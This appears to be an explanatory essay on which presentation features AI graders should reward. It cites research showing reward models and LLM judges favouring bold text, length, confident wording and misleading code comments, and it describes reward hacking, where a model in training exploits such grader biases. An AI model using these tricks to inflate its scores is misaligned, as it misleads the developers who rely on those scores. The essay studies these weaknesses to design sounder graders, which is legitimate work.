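# Which presentation features an AI grader should reward

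## What AI graders are and how presentation enters their scores

An AI grader is any model or procedure that scores or ranks pieces of work, such as answers to questions, essays, programs or research papers. Developers use these scores to rank AI systems and to train new ones to score higher. The two main kinds of grader are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. Both can score the same work differently when only its presentation changes. The substance of a piece of work is what it claims, shows and supports. Its presentation features are the ways the writer expresses that substance: layout, length, order, emphasis, tone and hedging.

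### Reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number instead of text. It takes in a question and an answer, and the number stands for how good the answer is. The training data contain no such numbers. They consist of pairs: a person, or another model, has read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Training therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

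$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose answer 1 is correct and comes as a short list, answer 2 is wrong and comes as one block of text, and the rater picks answer 1. An untrained reward model might score them 0.5 and 0. That gap of 0.5 translates to a 62% predicted chance that the rater picks answer 1. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty. If the scores move to 1.5 and −0.5, the gap is 2, the predicted chance is 88% and the penalty drops to 0.13. If the rater had picked answer 2, the penalty for those same scores would be 2.13, and training would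 narrow the gap.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of work or to choose between two. It needs no training comparisons of its own because its instructions are in the prompt, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). A typical rubric, used in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), has scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Rubrics make it possible to automate grading where no single answer is right, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rubric-based benchmarks for law, finance, science and consulting. Developers now also train models on such scores, a practice that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes as standard for tasks without checkable answers.

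### Why form gets into the score

Presentation can enter scores openly and by design. Soumik's rubric includes clarity as a criterion, so a judge that follows it should mark down a muddled answer. But most of the influence of presentation is unintended, and it starts with the people who make the comparisons.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a government-run website where visitors see two anonymous AI answers and pick one. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote each answer and for four other kinds of formatting.

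People can favour form even when it competes with correctness. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare two complete data-analysis reports on the users' own data, then gave 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the judges because their own opinions determined which report counted as more correct. The result is still a reason to be cautious about treating human votes as a measure of substance.

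Choices like these become training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that underlies many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. They may have liked lists, or the better answers may also have tended to use lists because people who take care over content take care over layout too. The labels can't show which explanation is right. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a label records only which response won, not why.

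Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being a list. If, as in the earlier example, the winner in every training pair is a correct list and the loser is neither correct nor a list, the data can determine only the total, $a + b$. A model with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ gives the winner an 88% chance, as does a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ or one with a point for each. All three receive the same penalty, so more data of this kind cannot separate them. Their predictions differ when a correct answer in one block of text is compared with a wrong answer in a list. The first model then gives the correct answer an 88% chance, the second 12%, and the third 50%.

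In real data the overlap is partial, so statistics can separate the effects to some extent, but not cleanly. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effect of bold at 27% when they fitted it alone, 19% alongside the other formatting features, and 11% once they added length and measures of language. Even a stable estimate would not show whether bold text swayed the voters or better models happen to use more of it. If formatting were pure bias, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to capability tests that involve no votes. But across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, was 0.717 before the correction and 0.703 after it, a difference well within the noise. The researchers conclude that only an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed could settle the question.

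Bharadwaj and colleagues had run a similar experiment. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and had both people and models choose between the versions. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so the model relied on form where its raters did not. Reward models went against the human majority more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for lists.

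LLM judges are not trained to match a particular set of raters, but they still carry over preferences from their training. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold and lists) and one in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of cases, and the fifth, GPT-4o, in 53%. Because only some judges strongly prefer markdown, an auditor has to measure the preference separately for each judge. None of the five is a current model.

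*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts all this into one line:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The judge's score $J$ is the sum of the work's true quality $r_{\text{true}}$, a bias term $B$ for the effects of features like wordiness and flattery, and random noise $\epsilon$. Reward hacking occurs when a system in training raises its score by exploiting errors or omissions in the grader instead of doing the intended task better. $B$ then grows while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls.

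In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe exploiting surface features, such as padding, flattery and formatting, as the most common form of reward hacking. Training amplifies even small preferences in a grader, so a bias too slight to change a ranking can still matter a great deal when the grader's score is used as a reward.

### An early statement of the problem

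*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, checked scores from LLM judges against tests with known answers. At the time, many research teams reported progress mainly or only as LLM-judge scores, and used those scores to claim better reasoning, accuracy and safety. The tests came from SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), a new collection of 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in all. The judge scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline.

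The most telling comparison concerns preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers took small models that had already learned from one of three sets of example answers, and scored each before and after this stage:

| Example answers | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
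| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge score rose every time, more than doubling in two cases, while world knowledge fell every time. Safety did improve, in one case by five points, so the judge was rewarding at least some real improvement. But a reader who saw only the judge scores would not know that world knowledge had fallen.

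The researchers ran a second experiment to find the cause, in which they systematically damaged the best-scoring model's answers. Making the answers sarcastic reduced the model's judge score by 96%, compressing them as far as possible reduced it by 63%, and changing one important fact in every answer reduced it by 13%. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge missed the errors or detected them and gave them little weight, but the effect on the score is the same either way.

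They also asked four judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.881 for correctness. This is weaker evidence of style's influence than it looks, because the same judge gave both verdicts, and a good overall impression could have raised the style score just as easily as good style could have raised the overall score.

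The abstract's claim that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures goes further than the data. In the paper's comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 with two established benchmarks that have known answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that with ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so figures like these from eight models are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. Feuer and colleagues caution that they studied only one judge benchmark and that others may behave differently.

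Later work has confirmed and refined this finding. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that writing style biases how LLM judges evaluate scientific ideas. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that the order of two answers has little effect on judges from 2026, which penalise padding but are still influenced by emotional tone and citations.

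### The puzzle, and a running example

Removing the bias term would produce a grader that ignores presentation. Such a grader would give full marks to a correct proof with undefined symbols, no paragraphs and steps in an order that no reader can follow, even if the assignment was to explain the theorem to students. A grader that rewards presentation freely, however, can give a high score to a polished proof with a gap in its argument.

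The equation doesn't settle whether clarity belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$ or in $B$. Someone has to decide that first, based on what the score is for. Length raises the same problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation between length and reward is irreducible, because longer answers sometimes tell the reader more.

In an invented example, a research team compares two methods, A and B, by running each method once on each of three datasets. Method A scores 2.1 points higher on average. The team tried no other datasets. It writes four versions of a 300-word report on the result.

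| Version | How it differs | How it states the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Continuous prose without headings or emphasis; gives the figures and names the datasets, but does not mention the single runs | "Method A scored 2.1 points higher than method B on average over three datasets." |
| Polished | Same claims, evidence and limits as the plain version, with headings, a small table and the result at the top in bold | "**Method A beat method B by 2.1 points** on average over three datasets." |
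| Inflated | Same figures, but the wording claims more than they support | "Method A decisively outperforms method B and sets a new standard for the field." |
| Carefully limited | Plain layout; adds how far the result reaches and what the team did not test | "Method A scored 2.1 points higher on average over three datasets. We ran each method once per dataset and tested no others, so chance may explain part of the gap." |

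The plain and polished versions differ only in form. The inflated version makes a larger claim on the same evidence, and the carefully limited version includes a true and relevant fact that the other three leave out. A grader could easily rank the inflated version above the limited one. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which can push models in training to replace hedged answers with confident ones.

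## Deciding what the score is meant to measure

The designer of a grader first has to decide what its scores are for, because the same change of presentation can deserve credit for one purpose and none for another. A merit score measures only the substance of a piece of work, while a reader-benefit score measures how well the work serves its reader. A developer may also use either score as a training signal, and then the important question is what a model will learn to do to raise it.

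### One edit under three purposes

The polished version of the report on methods A and B differs from the plain one only in layout. If a funding committee wants to know how strong the team's evidence is, the two versions should get the same merit score, because their evidence is the same. A product manager with thirty such reports to read will find the result faster in the polished version, so its reader-benefit score can rightly be higher, say 7 instead of 6.

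Suppose a developer trains a report-writing model on that reader-benefit score. The model can earn the extra point by adding headings and bold text to everything it writes, including two-sentence replies that need neither, while earning a point for better evidence would take more runs on more datasets. The developer may therefore cap or withhold credit for layout, even though readers do benefit from it. The carefully limited version deserves credit under all three purposes because it tells the reader about the single runs, which is a matter of substance.

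Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made a similar distinction for exams. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he treated it as a scientific question whether a test measures what people take it to measure, and as an ethical question whether a proposed use of the test is appropriate, given its social consequences. The same distinction applies to graders. If a grader's scores match experts' judgments of finished reports, that supports using it to rank reports, but it isn't evidence of how a model will write after being trained for thousands of steps to raise that score.

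### Construct-irrelevant variance

Testing specialists use the term "construct" for the quality a test should measure. Variation in scores that has nothing to do with the construct is construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics exam with long-winded questions has some, because slow readers lose marks. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test misses part of the construct, as a driving test without any parking would.

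In the equation $J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$, the choice of construct determines what belongs in $r_{\text{true}}$. Construct-irrelevant variance comes from differences in $B$ between pieces of work.

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the test. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, note that spelling, grammar and structure count in a writing exam. Their own test is meant to measure skills like collaboration by asking students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders, so they decided that writing quality should not count. They then checked whether their LLM-based scorer followed that decision, using 545 answers with an average score of 3.11 out of 5. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, which leaves a sentence barely legible, lowered the average only to 2.98. Pasting in a second copy of the whole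 answer lowered it to 2.82, whereas an older scoring system had rewarded the same trick. Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully raised the original average slightly, to 3.28. Although Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer, their approach of deciding what the score should measure before testing the grader against it is worth copying.

### What essay scoring learned from length and rare words

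Automated essay scoring had this problem long before language models. Ellis Page, who developed the first system in the 1960s, knew that a computer could not judge a student's diction but could count the words missing from a list of common ones. He expected students with better diction to use more of these less common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the field never moved far beyond such proxies.

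ETS has used its automated essay grader, e-rater, since 1999. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) report the common finding that a program scoring essays only by length agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a grader measures good writing. Their new version of e-rater used a small set of named features that they tried to keep relatively independent of essay length. But it still measured the development of ideas by the average length of an essay's parts and gave credit for long and rare words.

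Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT and a persistent critic of these systems, built a nonsense generator with three students to exploit such features. E-rater gave the top mark to 16 of the generator's 38 essays, and 14 of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. One top-scoring essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

No student could run the generator in an exam room, and milder manipulation raises scores less. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones. Perelman reports that scores rose only modestly. Coaching may have had a larger effect. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and suggested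 memorised passages as one possible explanation.

ETS had looked for such weaknesses early. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes essays that students and teachers wrote to fool the system. Later versions flag suspicious essays, but flagging doesn't change the scoring rule. Perelman notes that a version that could flag nonsense essays still gave them middling to high scores.

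Length looked like a good proxy for quality because of the conditions in which students wrote their exams. Perelman's chapter *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* reports that length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. These figures come from different tests, so time was not the only thing that varied, but they suggest that length was linked to quality largely because students were writing in a hurry on unfamiliar topics. A proxy that works in one setting therefore needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

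### Ignoring form altogether

One option is to give form no credit. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Auditor* when they compared models trained under ordinary conditions with models trained on deliberately varied styles and formats. They told the judge, GPT-5, to choose the better answer on logic, accuracy and depth alone, and to ignore style and tone, formatting, language, length and the order of the two answers.

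This suited their purpose, because they had varied the style themselves and wanted to know whether this had made the substance worse. A blanket rule also has practical advantages, because writers gain nothing from cosmetic changes and an auditor can treat any shift in score after reformatting, apart from noise, as an error.

But form is hard to exclude from the score. The same prompt's logic criterion includes whether the reasoning is "easy to follow", which depends partly on order and layout. Length is also hard to separate from substance. One of the edits that Zang and colleagues used to test reward models makes an answer more detailed, and the added detail may be substantive. A blanket rule against rewarding form also fails when the task requires clarity, as a proof written for students does. And since a judge may not follow an instruction to ignore formatting, the specifier still has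 to test whether it does.

### Giving form a score of its own

Academic reviewing offers a compromise. In recent years, the review forms of ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, have asked reviewers to rate presentation or clarity separately from the research, and to give an overall score. Authors can then see whether a paper lost marks for its evidence or its prose. The second version of e-rater has a similar structure, and Attali and Burstein let experts set the weight of each feature instead of using a statistical fit to set it.

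Those weights determine how many points of form equal one point of substance. Suppose the overall score is $0.8S + 0.2F$, where $S$ is the score for substance and $F$ the score for form, both out of ten. If the plain report has $S = 6$ and $F = 4$, it gets 5.6. The polished report has the same substance and $F = 8$, so it gets 6.4. The plain report would need $S = 7$ to match that score without improving its form. Four points of form are therefore worth one point of substance. A specifier who thinks this gives form too much weight can report the two scores separately, or use form only to break ties between reports with equal substance.

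Separate scores for form and substance are useful only if the grader can judge the two independently. The judges that Feuer and colleagues tested gave style verdicts that were almost perfectly correlated with their overall verdicts, so an auditor should check that a change of layout affects the form score but not the substance score.

### Letting readers decide

The case for following readers' preferences is that the work exists to serve them. Readers know things about their own needs that no rubric contains, and whoever defines the score needs a good reason to overrule them. But following their preferences works only if their choices reflect what they value.

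Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In a survey, 1,396 people rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness in AI answers. Each person then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each one and its position on the screen.

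Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the message, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 0.05 for cautionary phrases. The median answer was only 57 words, so the longer ones may well have contained more useful material, and the result doesn't prove that people reward padding.

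For the comparison with stated priorities, the researchers chose a measurable stand-in for each quality. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. People who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably give more credit for its stand-in. The average difference was 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the stand-ins were poor. The density of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer.

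Chen and colleagues then replaced the stand-ins with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. The average difference was now 0.93 points, and people did favour models that others considered strong on the qualities they themselves cared about. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but participants' relative priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict that weight. To find out how long answers should be, a specifier should therefore ask about length directly.

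So readers' scores are reasonable evidence for a reader-benefit score, but they can't define merit. People in the study perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and their average ratings of the 21 models on seven separate qualities correlated at 0.92 on average. Some of that overlap is probably real, because better models tend to be better at many things, but the overlap makes the individual ratings hard to interpret. In DSArena comparisons where one report had good figures and the other was more correct, users chose the more correct report less than half the time.

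### Code that is correct and code that people can maintain

Comments and variable names don't affect what a program does, so a score for correctness should not depend on them. Programmers who later change the program rely on both, so a score for maintainability should take them into account.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how well LLM judges follow the first of these rules. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then made six kinds of change that did not alter the programs' behaviour, and asked the judges whether each program was correct. The middle columns below show GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs, and the last column shows the effect each change should have on a maintainability score.

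| Change to the program | Correct programs judged correct | Incorrect programs judged correct | Deserved effect on maintainability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | – |
| Self-declared correctness: a comment says "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | None |
| Authority: a comment says an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | None |
| Reverse authority: a comment says a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | None |
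| Misleading task: comments misdescribe what the code does | 60.5% | 17.5% | Lower |
| Variable renaming: names become 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | Lower |
| Illusory complexity: an extra function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% | Lower |

For a correctness score, every row should match the first. Misleading comments did the most damage, causing GPT-4o to reject about 24 more correct programs in every hundred. A maintainability grader would be right to mark such comments down, since they will mislead the next programmer. Random variable names deserve no credit for correctness or maintainability, yet they made GPT-4o more likely to accept a program. Across all the judges and languages, renaming had this effect in 80% of cases. Moon and colleagues cite comprehension research suggesting that people would find such names harder to follow.

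Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding more did. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 37%. Asking this judge to write test cases first reduced the harm from misleading comments, but it did little against the "correct code" comment and lowered the judge's average accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. All of these judges are now old, so the size of each effect needs to be measured again on current models.

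Once developers know what a score is for, they can use simpler remedies. To score correctness, they can run tests, or delete the comments and standardise the variable names before passing the program to the judge. The same clean-up would ruin a maintainability score, which depends partly on those comments and names.

### Questions to answer in writing

The answers to the questions below later become rules about which edits may change the score. The sample answers are for a grader that helps the product manager with thirty reports.

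| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What decision will the score inform? | Which reports the manager should read first |
| Who reads the work, and what do they need from it? | A manager without statistical training, who must choose between two methods |
| What should the score measure? | The strength of the evidence, the accuracy of the claims, and how easily the manager can find and understand the result |
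| Which presentation features are part of that? | The order of the material and a readable table; bold text, tone and length earn nothing in themselves |
| How much substance can good form outweigh? | None; form decides only between reports with equal merit scores |
| What evidence, apart from agreement with raters, would show that the score works? | Managers who read high-scoring reports can correctly explain the result and its limits |
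| Will anyone train a model or coach writers to raise the score, and what is the cheapest way to raise it? | Yes, a report-writing model; it could add a table to every report, so tables earn no credit in training |

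## When being moved by presentation counts as being manipulated

A merit grader that scores the polished report slightly above the plain one could be responding to evidence of quality, since careful teams may also make careful tables. It could also have been manipulated. Philosophers have long tried to distinguish these two cases in people.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty or nag her until she gives in. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common.

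### What manipulation might be

One view is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Few real tactics bypass reasoning so completely, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a weaker version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that fits this version. A doctor has decided not to give a scarce treatment to a very old patient who insists on having it. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of saying that 90% do, and she decides that it is too risky. Both statements are true, and she doesn't realize that the wording changed her decision.

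Plenty of manipulation happens in the open. When Irving nags Tonya, for example, she can hardly fail to notice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may be drawn in even if they know exactly what the agent is doing. Hidden influence can also be harmless, since many sensible everyday judgments depend on mental processes that nobody notices.

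In his own 1996 account, Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make the target fall short of these standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and stirs up unfounded jealousy in him.

On this definition, manipulating people means leading their minds away from the state that the manipulator considers ideal. The manipulator's own standards count, just as a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes a character, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. Whatever Egon does to them for his own benefit, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so by this definition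 he never manipulates anyone.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out cases like the husband in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. He seems to be using pressure, which other philosophers place between persuasion and coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug takes it anyway because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Pressure doesn't explain every case either, because Iago doesn't need it to manipulate Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

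In a later paper, from 2018, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. His best example is Green, a politician who cares only about global warming. Because she can't win on that issue, she adopts whatever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. If those policies also happen to be right, her voters have good reasons for their choice and act on them. Yet Green seems to have manipulated them, since she would have argued for the opposite policies if those had been more popular. Massimo Renzo's 2025 version puts the fault in what happens to the target, saying that the manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. It is hard to apply this version to Green's voters, because they respond to their reasons quite well. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a more general difficulty, which is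 that such accounts need to specify which of the many kinds of reasons count (moral or self-interested, objective or as the person sees them).

Klenk thinks the other accounts focus too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they neglect. On his account, a manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works and doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the target. He compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speech without regard for truth. In one of Klenk's examples, a website owner with no intent to trick anyone runs software that tests several page designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. If that design tricks customers, the owner has manipulated them through indifference. Taken strictly, though, Klenk's account also seems to cover dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulation.

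Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. This approach suits whoever specifies the grader, since they must decide how to treat headings and hedges even if philosophers never agree on a definition.

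### Levy's case for nudges, and Keeling's reply

A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is nudging customers towards it. Presentation features affect graders in a similar way, by changing how the evidence is presented but not the evidence itself.

Critics object that nudges bypass reasoning. Defenders often answer that some influence of this kind is inevitable, because something has to be at eye level, just as every report needs some layout. The encyclopedia entry gives the good reply that this doesn't justify every use of such influence. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

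Neil Levy's more ambitious defence, in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy, 2017), is that some nudges don't bypass reasoning at all. His main example is the choice of who delivers a correction. American conservatives were more likely to accept a correction of a myth about President Obama's policies when it came from a conservative think tank through a conservative channel. Levy counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. By that standard, attention to the source qualifies, even though it looks like a bias when the evidence is no stronger. People can't check most of what they hear, so they have to rely on signs that a source is competent and means them well. Even children give less weight to informants who have been wrong before.

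*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (Levy, 2019) extends the argument to nudges in general by arguing that well-designed ones present reasons to mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. In one experiment it discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient with certain symptoms. When other specialists read that a colleague had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The experimenters called this a bias because the symptoms were the same. Levy disagrees because a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs. He likewise treats the framing of options as an implicit recommendation.

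In *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, Keeling (2017) replied to the first of these papers that an influence can work through a person's reasoning and still wrong them. Suppose you must choose between A and B, and only two pieces of evidence matter. Either one alone would give you overriding reason to choose A, but both together would decisively favour B. If I tell you about only one, you will reason well and choose A. I have deceived you by relying on your reasoning, without interfering with it. Keeling also argues that even a transparent policy can be disrespectful. For example, a law that made newspapers print opposing views to open readers' minds would treat them as incapable of choosing their own sources.

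In his reply, *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy accepts that nudges can deceive, but points out that arguments can too. Critics of nudges need to show that they are worse than other ways of changing minds, and the fact that they can deceive doesn't show this. As for the newspapers, he sees nothing disrespectful in making information available to readers who are free to ignore it.

Levy's reply works as a defence of nudges in general, but it concedes the point that matters most for grading, which is that someone can mislead a person through that person's own good reasoning. Showing that a feature engages a grader's reasoning therefore doesn't show that the grader should respond to it. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well when nudged, but raises a distinct worry that designers can count on this reasoning to steer people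 towards the designers' own ends.

### From the writer to the grader

Most of these theories are about what the influencer does or intends. A specifier has to decide what the grader should respond to, and whether the writer is being manipulative doesn't settle that. If Green submitted one of her speeches to a merit grader, the grader should give her full credit for a sound argument, however cynical her motives. A student who pads an essay because a teacher once told her that long essays are thorough isn't manipulating anyone, but the padding still deserves no credit.

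When the writer is a trained model, its intentions may be unclear or absent, which causes trouble for several accounts:

- **Trickery.** Klenk notes that if a system has no intention to mislead, this account will not count its behaviour as manipulation, even when it looks like a clear case. A specifier can keep part of the idea by asking whether a feature tends to give the grader a false belief about the work, whatever produced it.
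- **Hidden influence.** It isn't obvious what it would mean for an LLM judge to be aware of an influence. An auditor could check whether the judge's written explanation mentions the feature, but such explanations may leave out what actually changed the score.
- **Pressure.** A grader has no friendship to lose and no meal to refuse. A submission can still plead that the writer's job depends on a high score, but a specifier needs no theory of pressure to rule that irrelevant.
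- **Tracking reasons.** This account survives best, and its main difficulty becomes easier to handle. The reasons that count are those that bear on what the score is meant to measure.
- **Carelessness.** Klenk suggests that indifference can be a matter of function instead of intention, so that one asks what a feature is there to do. If training has reinforced a model's use of bold text because it raised the score, then raising the score is what the bold text is for, even if no one planned it.

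To detect indifference, Klenk proposes comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. An auditor could approximate this by comparing a model's reports from before and after training against the grader, and looking for features that became more common without benefiting readers. This comparison can identify features to examine, but it can't settle how many points to deduct. Training on a score is indifferent to everything except the score, so it selects a model's true statements in the same way as its decorative headings. Klenk himself sees a risk that his account will make all generative AI count as manipulative, which would erase the distinction it is supposed to draw.

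He also doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from the text alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a fair reminder or part of a guilt trip, depending on the circumstances. A grader with a list of forbidden phrases would therefore penalise some honest writers and miss many manipulative ones.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to measure manipulation. They define it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition requires intent, but their measurements don't depend on it. They separate harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from harm in the outcome. To measure process harm, they count eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's messages,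 such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. To measure outcome harm, they check whether people change their beliefs or behaviour.

Their experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side of a question about public policy, investments or health, and the rest read static cards. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one of the cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy, although both did so more often than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, but this is only a correlation, and the model may have used such appeals when people were already resisting.

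These were people, not AI graders, but the separation is worth copying. An auditor who counts suspicious features in a model's reports has measured the process, but would have to measure separately whether those features raise the score. A feature that looks innocent may raise it more than one that looks like a trick.

### The disclosure test

The hidden-influence account suggests a first working test, which is whether the grader would keep the score if it knew why the writer included the feature. The table applies this test to the report on methods A and B, assuming the least flattering motive in each case.

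| Feature | Disclosed motive | Merit score | Reader-benefit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small table of results | "Reports with tables get higher scores." | Any credit for the table should go | Credit stands if the table helps the manager |
| "Decisively outperforms" | "Graders mistake confidence for quality." | Any credit for the phrase should go | Any credit for the phrase should go |
| The sentence about single runs | "Graders like to see limits." | Credit stands, because the sentence is true and affects how strong the result is | Credit stands, because the manager needs to know |

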